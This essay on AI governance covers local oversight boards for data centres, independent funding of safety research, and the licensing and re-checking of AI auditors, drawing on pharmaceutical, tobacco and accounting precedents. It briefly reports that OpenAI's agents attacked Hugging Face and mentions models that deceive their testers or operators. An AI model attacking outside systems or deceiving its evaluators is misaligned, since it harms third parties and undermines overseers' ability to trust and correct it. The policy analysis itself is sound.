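Local people are well placed to oversee the data centres that run AI, because they can see, hear and breathe many of the effects. A board can measure noise and exhaust fumes, check how much water a site draws, and ask who will pay for new power lines. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI ran gas turbines to power its data centre before it had an air pollution permit for them. In the spring of 2025, the mayor said only 15 were operating. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, commissioned aerial thermal images that showed heat coming from 33. A local board with a small budget could have done the same.

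Public purchasing is also a suitable area for a local board to oversee. A city can refuse to buy a system unless the seller answers questions, which gives a board more influence than it would have over a private company. But the city first has to know what it uses. A state audit of New York City's own AI noted that the city relies on its agencies to report their tools (City & State, 2026). A board could compare those reports with purchasing records, but it would still miss free chatbots and AI features that a supplier had added to old software.

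AI systems used by police and hospitals need local checks because a tool that works in one place can fail in another. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Patients on an oversight board could have insisted on such a study before doctors relied on the program, even though they could not have run it themselves. They could also say how many false alarms they would accept, which is partly a matter of values.

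None of this helps a board much in judging the capabilities of unreleased models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a board next to the data centre would have seen little more than the building's electricity use. Power use shows roughly how much computing is happening, but not whether a model has learned to break into computers or deceive its testers. A developer can also train a model in one county, test it in another and run it in several others, so a local board may see only part of the process.

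Even a perfectly informed county board would have no authority to accept a catastrophic risk on everyone else's behalf. Its consent to a data centre should count only as consent to the noise, water use and power lines. A developer that cites a friendly local board as evidence that its models are safe is claiming more than the board could know.

### What makes these boards weak

The communities closest to a site often have the most to gain from it. The Memphis council voted to spend a quarter of the city's property tax from xAI on neighbourhoods within five miles of the data centre. That compensates people who live with the pollution, but it also gives them a reason to want the site to grow. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres provide a large share of the county's tax revenue, so a strict oversight board there could reduce funding for schools.

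Even honest board members can be influenced by the people they meet, who will include those who would lose work if a site closed but seldom anyone from another state whom the model might harm. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council had an advantage because fishermen and tourist businesses had just lost a great deal of money through the oil industry's carelessness. Few places have yet suffered a comparable loss from AI, so fewer residents have a strong financial reason to be strict.

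Leaving members unpaid also limits who can serve. The Oil Pollution Act's default rules cover travel expenses but forbid paying council members. A retired engineer may accept this, but a nurse on night shifts will probably resign after a few months. A company can pay staff to attend every meeting for 20 years, and they will soon know more about the board's history than its members do.

All four bodies in the table above are on the lowest rung of the ladder of powers, but they are not useless. Politicians who ignore a board suffer some political damage if its advice is public and they have to answer it. The damage is small, however, when few voters are paying attention, and technical reviews of AI systems rarely attract much attention.

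### A model charter

A county that expects a large AI data centre could borrow the best parts of these arrangements. The figures below are only illustrative.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Seats | 13 voting members: five residents drawn by lot, four people chosen by local organisations and four chosen by the county and its towns. The developer, the electricity company and regulators attend without votes |
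| Eligibility | No job, contract or shares with the developer, now or in the past two years |
| Terms | Three years, renewable once, with about a third of the seats changing each year |
| Budget | $1.5 million a year, rising with inflation |
| Pay | A daily fee, plus travel and childcare |
| Expert help | At least 40% of the budget, for advisers whom the board chooses and for new measurements |
| Information | Everything local regulators hold, answers from the developer within ten working days, and a list of whatever it withholds |
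| Advice | Officials wait up to 60 days for the board's advice and answer each recommendation in writing |

The lottery makes it harder for a company or a mayor to fill the board with friends, and it brings in people who would never volunteer. Organisations supply the members who already know the subject. Neither the organisations nor the local governments have a majority alone. At least one organisation should represent people who bear the costs of the site but benefit little from its taxes, such as electricity customers outside the county.

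The developer should fund the board through the state, and the developer's operating permit should be valid only while it pays. This copies the strongest part of the Alaskan law without the renegotiation every three years. A payment of $1.5 million a year would be 0.015% of the cost of building a $10 billion data centre. If the developer might go bankrupt or leave, an endowment would protect the board even better.

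Some information, such as the layout of security systems, will have to stay secret. Three board members, including at least one drawn by lot, could read it under a confidentiality agreement and tell the others whether it changed their advice. This is weaker than the full disclosure Ayres and Braithwaite propose, but a company would find it harder to win over three people from different backgrounds than one chairman.

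The board should receive a yearly statement about the models themselves from the developer's independent auditor. It would give the date and scope of the last audit, how much access the auditor had, and whether any serious finding remained unresolved. The board could not check the findings, but if two years passed without an audit, it could publicly ask why.

The rules for removing members need the most care, because a board that officials can dismiss will learn to please them. Members should lose their seats only for hiding a conflict of interest, repeated absence or leaking protected information, and only after a two-thirds vote of the board, with a right of appeal to a judge. An organisation could also recall its own representative, but only through an open vote of its members, so that a company could not arrange the recall privately with the organisation's leaders. Every three years the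 state auditor would check whether the board still represented the area and did its work. If the board failed, the county would have to choose new members within 90 days, and the old ones would stay until then so that the developer was never without a board overseeing it.

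## Putting safety research money in an independent fund

A community board with $1.5 million a year can pay for noise measurements and a few advisers, but it cannot pay a laboratory to find out whether a new model deceives its operators. AI companies and their shareholders provide much of the money for such research. Some of these donors give it to an intermediary fund so that someone else picks the researchers. This makes the research more independent only if the donors also give up their other ways of influencing it.

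### What a donor can still control

The simplest way to steer research is to choose the subject. In August 2026 OpenAI gave grants to 14 outside projects to test, challenge and build on ideas from its paper on industrial policy, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The recipients are free to conclude that those ideas are bad, but they will be working on questions that OpenAI raised. An economist who wanted to study a different question would have to find another donor.

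A donor can also leave the decisions to a panel but choose its members. Reviewers tend to like research that resembles their own. A panel of engineers who build models would probably prefer a proposal for a better safety filter over a study of whether companies should build such models at all, even if every reviewer were sincere.

Most grants run out after a few years. A laboratory that has hired five people on a two-year grant needs another grant to keep them, so its director has a reason to avoid annoying the donor long before the donor decides whether to renew. And if a donor renews only the grants it likes, the surviving laboratories will mostly be ones whose results it liked, even if nobody altered a result.

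Access matters more in AI than in most fields because nobody can buy the inner workings of a leading closed model, whereas a chemist who falls out with a drug company can usually still buy the drug. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a six-month fellowship that gives outside researchers stipends, technical support and access to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI decides how long that access lasts. In March 2023 the company gave only a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that many academic papers had used. It kept Codex available to researchers after they complained.

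A donor may also influence what the researchers publish through the same approval and delay clauses that developers can impose on auditors. Even without such clauses, the donor can publicize the results it likes and leave the others in a journal that few people read.

### Sponsorship and results in drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on whether sponsorship changes results, because most drug trial reports state who paid and many trials address similar questions. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 75 studies that had compared more than 8,000 trials. Andreas Lundh and the other reviewers found that company-sponsored research reported favourable results for a treatment 27% more often than other research, and favourable overall conclusions 34%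 more often. If 60 out of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 76 out of 100 sponsored trials would.

Companies may sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising, so these percentages do not measure dishonesty. The reviewers also found that sponsored trials were no worse at the usual precautions, such as assigning patients at random, and were more often properly blinded, meaning that patients and doctors did not know who was getting which treatment. The reviewers had too little evidence on side effects to show a difference either way. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* explains that an earlier edition of the review, which analysed 48 papers, found that sponsored studies were less likely to detect harm.

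A sponsor can get a favourable result by choosing the question a study addresses. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues looked at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. When a drug company paid for the trial, its own drug came out ahead 90% of the time, so two companies could each have trials showing that their drug beat the other's. One way to do this is to give the rival drug at an unsuitable dose. Every measurement in such a trial can be accurate, so checking only the data would not reveal the problem.

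Adding another funder may help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of the trials that companies funded alone favoured the company's treatment, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. This is weak evidence because companies may choose to fund trials of their most promising drugs alone, and trials with favourable results may attract more citations.

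Nobody appears to have done anything comparable for AI safety. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. Such ties are common, then, but the study does not show how they affect findings. A comparison like Cochrane's would be harder in AI safety because researchers often disagree about whether a result reflects well or badly on a model. If AI resembles medicine, the bias will mostly be in which dangers and models researchers study, and an independent fund can help correct that.

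### Tobacco companies and carmakers

In January 1954, American cigarette companies announced in more than 400 newspapers that they would pay for independent research into smoking and health. The body they created, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, looked respectable because a board of established scientists chose most of the projects and recipients could publish what they found. The council spent roughly $300 million over four decades.

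Much of this money went to sound research on subjects that had little to do with cigarettes, such as how cancer develops and inherited susceptibility. The companies could then tell the public that scientists were still looking for the causes of cancer. In a 1989 survey, most of the scientists the council was funding believed that smoking was addictive and caused fatal diseases. Their honesty did not spoil the scheme, because the companies needed the research to continue more than they needed it to reach a particular answer.

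From the 1960s, industry lawyers also chose "special projects", which bypassed the scientific board and often funded people who might testify for the companies. The council closed under the 1998 legal settlement between the companies and American states. That year, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 articles whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten of the other 75.

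The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, began in 1980 with a similar conflict. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers needed research on exhaust fumes that both would believe. Its *HEI Strategic Plan 2025-2030* (2025) describes an independent nonprofit in partnership with both, which pay roughly equal shares of its core budget. In 1986, 24 manufacturers sponsored it, according to *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

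According to slides from the Health Effects Institute, the EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors have to agree on the board of directors, so neither side can fill it with allies. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. A research committee selects projects by open competition. When a project ends, a separate review committee examines the results and writes a commentary. The institute publishes all results with the commentary, whether or not a sponsor likes them.

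The separation is useful because people who picked a study have a reason to defend it. The review committee had no part in the choice, so it loses nothing by finding that the work was poor. Sponsors keep some influence over what is studied because, according to the Health Effects Institute, the research committee consults them about priorities before it invites applications. Outside specialists then assess each application, the research committee makes its selection, and the board checks that the process was fair.

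| | Council for Tobacco Research | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Cigarette companies | The EPA and vehicle makers |
| Who chose the leaders | The companies | Both sponsors, by agreement |
| Who chose the projects | A scientific board, and lawyers for special projects | The research committee |
| Who reviewed the results | Journals, if the scientists submitted them | A separate committee |
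| What came out | What the scientists published; lawyers could keep special projects private | Every result, with a commentary |

### The Six Cities reanalysis

The institute's best-known work concerned a study it had not funded. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on more than 8,000 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After allowing for smoking and other factors, they found the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, than in the cleanest, Portage in Wisconsin. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

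Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis and opened the data to an outside team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team compared samples of the computer files with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculations. It also tried other statistical methods and looked for other explanations, such as differences in income or climate between cities. A special panel reviewed the work. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Conflicts of Interest policy* allows such panels for studies with direct importance for regulation.

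In 2000 the team reported that it had reproduced the 26% figure almost exactly, that other methods gave similar results, and that the effect was stronger among people with less education. A body half funded by carmakers had confirmed a result that justified stricter pollution rules.

This is encouraging, but carmakers had less at stake than cigarette companies, because fine particles also come from power stations and factories. The argument also continued after the reanalysis, and in 2018 the EPA itself proposed to restrict its use of studies whose data the public could not see.

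The institute's design also relies on its sponsors wanting different things. The EPA and the carmakers would each object if the board favoured the other. A government that wants its AI companies to succeed might not object to a board that favoured them. A similar institute for AI would probably need another sponsor with something to lose from unsafe models, such as insurers or hospitals.

### The AI Safety Fund

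The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists contributed, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit, administered the fund at first. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Forum promised an advisory committee that would include independent experts.

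In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund itself. There is no sign that the companies pushed Meridian out, but its closure removed the only organisation separating the developers from the grants. The Forum has not announced a search for a replacement.

In December 2025 the Forum named 11 recipients of a second round of grants, worth more than $5 million. It had chosen them from over 100 proposals. They included Apollo Research and SecureBio, both of which have since examined Forum members' models or safety work. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* refers to "a rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent obstacles to progress in AI safety, and the Forum, an association of developers, will decide which obstacles are urgent. Appointing a new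 outside administrator and publishing the reviewers' names and employers would be inexpensive improvements.

### The Alignment Project

The British government's AI Security Institute runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project. Its first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The British, Canadian and Australian governments support it, along with charities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

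OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that this money does not influence selection and only increases the number of approved projects the fund can afford. The claim is believable for the first round, because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI announced its gift. It would be less believable in a later round if the institute had come to count on another gift.

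The UK AI Security Institute chooses what the fund supports. Its *Our priority research areas* restricts the fund to ways of reducing risks from misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims that people did not intend. Outside experts advise on the fund's direction. The institute lists one of them, Zico Kolter, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He also joined OpenAI's board in 2024. He may well give excellent advice, but the list should disclose that connection.

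The institute also tests models from several of the companies that contribute, which gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. That incentive is fairly weak, because the companies' money pays for outside research and the institute's own testers would keep their jobs without it. A more immediate problem for the researchers is that further grants are uncertain. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (February 2026) reported that a second round was likely later in the year. The institute has since announced that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it still expects to offer other academic grants.

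### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than either of these funds but is much less independent of a developer. The nonprofit controls OpenAI, and Bret Taylor chairs both, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). At the end of 2025, its OpenAI shares and rights to more were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In March 2026 it pledged to give away $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It would lose more than that, nearly $1.7 billion, if the value of its shares and rights fell by 1%.

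Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the foundation's work on what it calls AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he says the foundation has chosen to work on biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effect on young people, and mentions more than $130 million in grants it was about to finalise. He also calls for independent institutions to evaluate models. If the foundation pays for such institutions, it will be funding critics of a company it controls and owns shares in, and a sufficiently damaging report would reduce the value of those shares by more than the total of its grants. Its recent appointment of Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the board should help it recognise good research, but doesn't remove this conflict of interest.

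The foundation also gives community grants, mostly to local charities exploring how to use AI. In 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 organisations. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final decisions, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A youth orchestra in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation announced another $50 million for 163 organisations.

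Recipients can spend the money as they like and need not use OpenAI's products, but the foundation chose the subjects for 2026, which are community services, the arts and local journalism. OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) also excludes think tanks and university research centres, where much of the critical research on AI companies takes place. The exclusion could simply reflect a wish to help small charities, but it still means this money will pay for very little scrutiny of OpenAI.

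OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that nearly 3,000 organisations applied in the first round, or about 14 for every one that won. An unsuccessful applicant that hopes to try again has some reason to avoid criticising OpenAI, so the grants could influence many more organisations than receive them. Nobody has shown that any applicant held back criticism for this reason, but it would be very hard to detect.

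The foundation could reduce these conflicts by irrevocably giving its safety money to a separate body whose board it could not appoint alone, as at the Health Effects Institute. It could also require OpenAI to offer that body's researchers the same model access as its own fellows.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, already funds its Oversight Board through a trust. The board has reviewed the company's decisions to remove or keep posts since 2020. Meta committed $130 million to the trust in 2019, expecting the money to last about six years, and added $150 million in 2022. Trustees manage the money and pay the board's members. Meta must obey the board's rulings on particular posts but can reject its broader recommendations.

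Under this arrangement, the board has openly criticised Meta. In 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but condemned Facebook for making it indefinite. It also disclosed that Facebook had refused to answer seven of its 46 questions about the case. In 2025 it criticised Meta for hastily announcing major changes to its content rules.

The trust has therefore given the board's members enough security to speak, but much less influence over what they may examine. Meta wrote the board's charter, chose its first co-chairs and determined which kinds of decision users could appeal. A research fund with a secure income could be limited in the same way if a developer refused to let the fund's researchers study the models that mattered most.

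### Instalments or an endowment

Meta's trust protected the Oversight Board from a sudden funding cut, but the money would eventually run out, and Meta would then have to decide whether to contribute again. The founders of an AI safety fund can choose how often its donor makes that decision.

Suppose a developer promises a fund $100 million over ten years, in yearly payments of $10 million. After three years it has paid $30 million and can still withhold $70 million. If the fund's director thinks that paying for a study critical of the developer would add 20 percentage points to the chance that the developer cancels the remaining payments, the study costs the fund an extra $14 million on average. A director could turn down a good $500,000 proposal for that reason without speaking to the developer.

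The developer could instead give the whole $100 million at the start as an irrevocable endowment, so that it has nothing left to withhold. But if the endowment earns 4% a year and the fund spends only those earnings, it can spend $4 million a year instead of $10 million. The endowment would have to be $250 million for the fund to spend $10 million a year indefinitely.

The fund could also receive everything at the start and spend it all over ten years. At the same rate of interest, it could spend each year

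$100 million × 0.04 ÷ (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) ≈ $12.3 million.

A donor could match the original promise of $10 million a year by giving only about $81 million on the first day, because the unspent money earns interest.

| Arrangement | Yearly spending | Donor can withhold after year three |
|---|---|---|
| Ten yearly payments | $10 million | $70 million |
| Ten yearly payments, always three years in advance | $10 million | $40 million |
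| $100 million at the start, spent over ten years | $12.3 million | Nothing |
| $100 million at the start, kept permanently | $4 million | Nothing |

A fund that spends everything within ten years probably suits AI safety best. A permanent endowment saves most of its money for later decades, when research on today's dangers may no longer be useful. But by about the eighth year, the director of a ten-year fund will want another large gift and may become cautious again. Recruiting other donors early would help.

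Donors can reasonably prefer to pay in instalments, because an endowed fund can become complacent and waste the money, and a donor that has already paid everything can do nothing about it. The gift agreement could let an independent reviewer move the money to another charity if the fund neglected its purpose. This would protect the donor against waste without letting it punish the fund for an unwelcome study.

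Like an auditor's staff, the endowment should also sell any shares it receives in AI developers. Such gifts may become common. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the head of Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack.

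### Letting local people choose the grants

In participatory grant-making, a fund's intended beneficiaries decide who gets the money. At the Disability Rights Fund, for instance, disabled activists share decisions about grants with donors. Participants' votes bind the donor, whereas a donor can ignore advice from a consultation such as the temporary commission OpenAI convened in 2025.

Local people have less reason than a developer's staff to prefer research that leads to a better product. But most of them, like the members of a local oversight board, cannot judge technical work on advanced models, so a confident applicant might persuade them to fund a bad idea.

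A fund could divide the choice of projects between technical reviewers and residents. Suppose it receives 60 proposals. The reviewers reject the 40 that seem unlikely to work, and a panel of residents chooses eight of the remaining 20. The reviewers should publish their reasons for each rejection. Otherwise, they could remove every proposal that would embarrass a developer before the residents saw it.

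OpenAI's rules for 2026 show how a donor can let others choose grants while keeping control of what the grants are for. Community foundations may apply for money to distribute locally, but every grant they make must fit the OpenAI Foundation's focus areas. They also cannot receive the unrestricted money that other recipients get. Some of these conditions are ordinary precautions against fraud, but the focus-area requirement might force a community foundation to turn down residents who want to study AI in local policing.

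Local panels also have conflicts of interest. The people who know a town's charities best usually work for them, volunteer for them or are married to someone who does. If applicants judge one another, each has a reason to mark down its strongest rival. Members who sit on several panels may trade favours, and a charity that gets a tenth of its budget from the fund is unlikely to welcome a new member who wants to spend the money elsewhere.

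Asking committee members to leave the room when a friend's application comes up may not prevent favoritism. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold examined 114 applications for fellowships from Sweden's Medical Research Council in 1995. Applicants with ties to a committee member received higher scores than equally productive applicants without them, even though that member took no part in scoring them. The other reviewers seem to have favored people connected to their colleague. Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten found a similar advantage in 2004 data. Expert panels on AI safety face the same problem because the field is so small that most reviewers will know many of the applicants.

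Neighbouring regions could exchange panels, so that people from Memphis judged proposals from northern Virginia and vice versa. Panel members would know what it is like to live near a data centre but would have fewer friends among the applicants. They would also know less about which local groups could be trusted with money, so they should hear from residents before they vote. An organisation that employed a panel member should not be able to apply until a year after that member left the panel.

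## Licensing auditors, re-checking their work and detecting capture

An auditor with a secure income, staff without conflicts of interest and full access to a developer can still do careless or dishonest work, so someone has to oversee the auditors. The overseer can license them, repeat some of their audits, and take reports from people who saw something go wrong. Two California laws use some of these tools, and the FRONTIER Act would add others.

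### How an auditor could lose its licence

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write procedures for suspending or terminating an independent verification organisation (IVO). The text in GovBuddy lists six matters the procedures must cover: failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list does not include reaching a wrong conclusion, so an IVO that called a dangerous model safe could probably keep its status if it had followed an accepted method and kept good records. That is fair to an honest but unlucky auditor, but it may also encourage IVOs to put more care into their records than into evaluating the model.

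An earlier version of the bill would have created a specialised commission to write these procedures, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law gives the job to an agency with many other duties.

AB 1405 covers more auditors. Its register will be compulsory from 2029, so an auditor removed from it would lose the right to check compliance with California law. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency may then investigate. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

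Complaints are likely to come from developers who consider their auditor too harsh, since a developer has no reason to report a lenient one. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the developer, so outsiders will seldom know enough to complain. The best source of complaints about leniency is probably someone inside the audit firm, such as a junior analyst whose manager deleted her finding. The law bars the firm from stopping her from reporting this or punishing her for it, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe the firm broke the rules.

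Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends registers and complaint channels like these. It also recommends regular competence tests, peer review and published disciplinary decisions, none of which AB 1405 requires. The version of the bill in CalMatters does make auditors keep their evidence for ten years, so inspectors could examine it if the agency later added inspections.

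The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is stricter. It would require a Commerce Department official to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan for assessing developers was materially misleading, if its methods became obsolete, or if it seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence or broke its other duties under the bill. The official would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions against catastrophe, unless the IVO had reported the faults.

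| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor can lose | A designation that no developer has to look for | The right to do these audits in California | The right to assess the largest developers |
| Whether a wrong conclusion counts | Only as a sign of incompetence or poor standards | Only if the auditor broke the law's rules | Yes, unless the exception applies |
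| How officials learn of bad work | The IVO's annual report, and whatever else the agency adds | Misconduct reports | The IVO's reports, and extra assessments on demand |
| Routine repeats of audits | None | None | None |

### Honesty or excessive caution

To use the exception, an IVO must show that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. It must also show that the model fell short because the developer did not carry out the remedy, not because of any weakness in the IVO's own work. Officials could revoke a licence as soon as they had good evidence that a verified model's safeguards were inadequate, without waiting for a disaster.

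In some ways this rewards honesty. If an IVO reports a fault and the developer ignores it, the blame shifts to the developer. Later reports count too, so an IVO that realises it missed something earlier has a reason to admit it.

But the rule could also produce too many warnings. Suppose an IVO's licence is worth $20 million in future profit, and it sees signs of a fault that has a 2% chance of being real and later discovered by officials. Staying silent would cost the IVO an average of $400,000 in lost profit. If a warning costs only $50,000 in extra work and annoyance, the IVO will issue one whenever that chance is above 0.25%. A report with 300 such warnings would protect the IVO, but the developer could not tell which fault to fix first. The IVO also has a reason to recommend drastic remedies, such as withdrawing the model, because modest ones might later prove inadequate.

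The result changes if the developer can easily replace the IVO. If a warning carries a 20% risk of losing a client worth $10 million, it costs the IVO $2 million on average, and the IVO will stay silent about any fault with less than a 10% chance of later harming it. The same rule could therefore make an IVO too cautious if it is assigned to the developer, but too reluctant to report faults if the developer hires it.

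A scoring system could discourage both. The IVO would attach a probability to each warning, and the overseer would later compare these with what repeat audits found. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the fault was real and 0 if it was not. Suppose ten of 100 warnings turn out to be real. An IVO that gave each a 90% chance has an average penalty of 0.73, while one that gave each a 10% chance has an average penalty of 0.09. An IVO does best by stating the probability it believes. This works only for faults that somebody can later confirm or rule out, which excludes many judgements about rare catastrophes.

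Fathom favors the revocation power because it would make competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". However, the bill punishes an honest miss as severely as deliberate concealment. An official who thinks revocation is too harsh for an honest miss might avoid making the finding, because revocation would then be mandatory.

### Breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

The European Union has long relied on licensed private inspectors. A company that wants to sell a riskier medical device must get a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has approved and that the company chooses and pays.

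TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection body, certified the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone gel instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors examined the company's documents and quality system but did not test the gel. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then around 300,000 women in some 65 countries had the implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

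There is no good evidence that TÜV Rheinland knew PIP was deceiving it, so this is a case of weak inspection rather than proven capture. A German patient who sued the inspectors argued that they could have caught PIP by comparing its purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it made. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. French courts disagreed about whether the inspectors were liable, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

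The EU responded by sending joint teams of national and European experts to inspect the notified bodies, and by requiring surprise visits to manufacturers. These changes directly addressed the failure at PIP, but some notified bodies left the business, and others took years to qualify under the new rules. Only about 20 had qualified when the rules took full effect in May 2021. In 2023, with devices still waiting for certificates, the EU gave many manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to comply. Illinois or Congress could face the same choice between a strict licence and a deadline that developers can meet, and they would start with far fewer auditors.

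### The American accounting board

Before 2002, large American accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review that became public in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. A levy on listed companies and stockbrokers funds the PCAOB.

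The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose audits, mostly risky ones, and read the working papers. They publish the serious failings they find in those audits. The board keeps criticism of a firm's general quality controls private for a year, then publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem. This gives the firm a reason to fix problems quickly, though investors may rely on a weak firm in the meantime.

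Researchers have found that inspections improve audits, at least somewhat. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied auditors of companies listed in America, comparing those in countries that let the board inspect them with those in countries that did not. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, but studies within America also suggest that inspections help. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that auditors criticised the controls of more companies after inspectors found more faults in the auditors' own work. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements once inspections began, which suggests that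 they trusted the figures more.

The evidence on published reports is less encouraging. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that companies did not seem to choose auditors on the basis of the board's reports, and that the reports were less informative than the old peer reviews. Inspection also drove out small auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 that left the market between 2001 and 2008, and found that their work had been worse on average. The United States still had enough accounting firms without them, but in a field as small as AI auditing, losing even five bad auditors might leave some audits undone.

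Two decades of inspections have not made bad audits rare. Staff at the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors look for risky ones, but an ordinary investor reading those companies' accounts would not have known that anything was wrong.

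An audit firm can corrupt its inspectors. From 2015, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that its US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, planned to inspect. Former board employees whom KPMG had hired helped it get the lists, as did one person who still worked at the board. KPMG staff then reviewed and revised the working papers for some of these audits. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle this case and another over cheating in training exams. A body that repeats AI audits would need to choose them at random, tell as few people as possible which ones it has chosen, and restrict its staff's moves to audit firms.

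Politicians can weaken such a body too. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and transfer its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the proposal, but the SEC removed the board's head that July.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could pay more than a government department. It could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. They recommend that it have several funding sources and many board members from outside both AI and auditing. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members. That would make it harder for one country to protect its own developers, though governments that disagreed about AI might leave seats empty for months.

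### When auditors are too few to punish

Suppose the Commerce Department has licensed three IVOs, and each assesses two of the six largest developers. If it revokes one licence, two developers will have no assessor, and the remaining IVOs will each have to take on 50% more work to cover them. Officials may decide that a bad IVO is better than none, and an IVO that expects this has little reason to fear losing its licence.

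Accounting has already faced this problem. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors let it pay $456 million instead of putting it on trial. Andersen's collapse had left only four very large accounting firms, and many observers thought the government was afraid of losing another. Scholl writes that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business.

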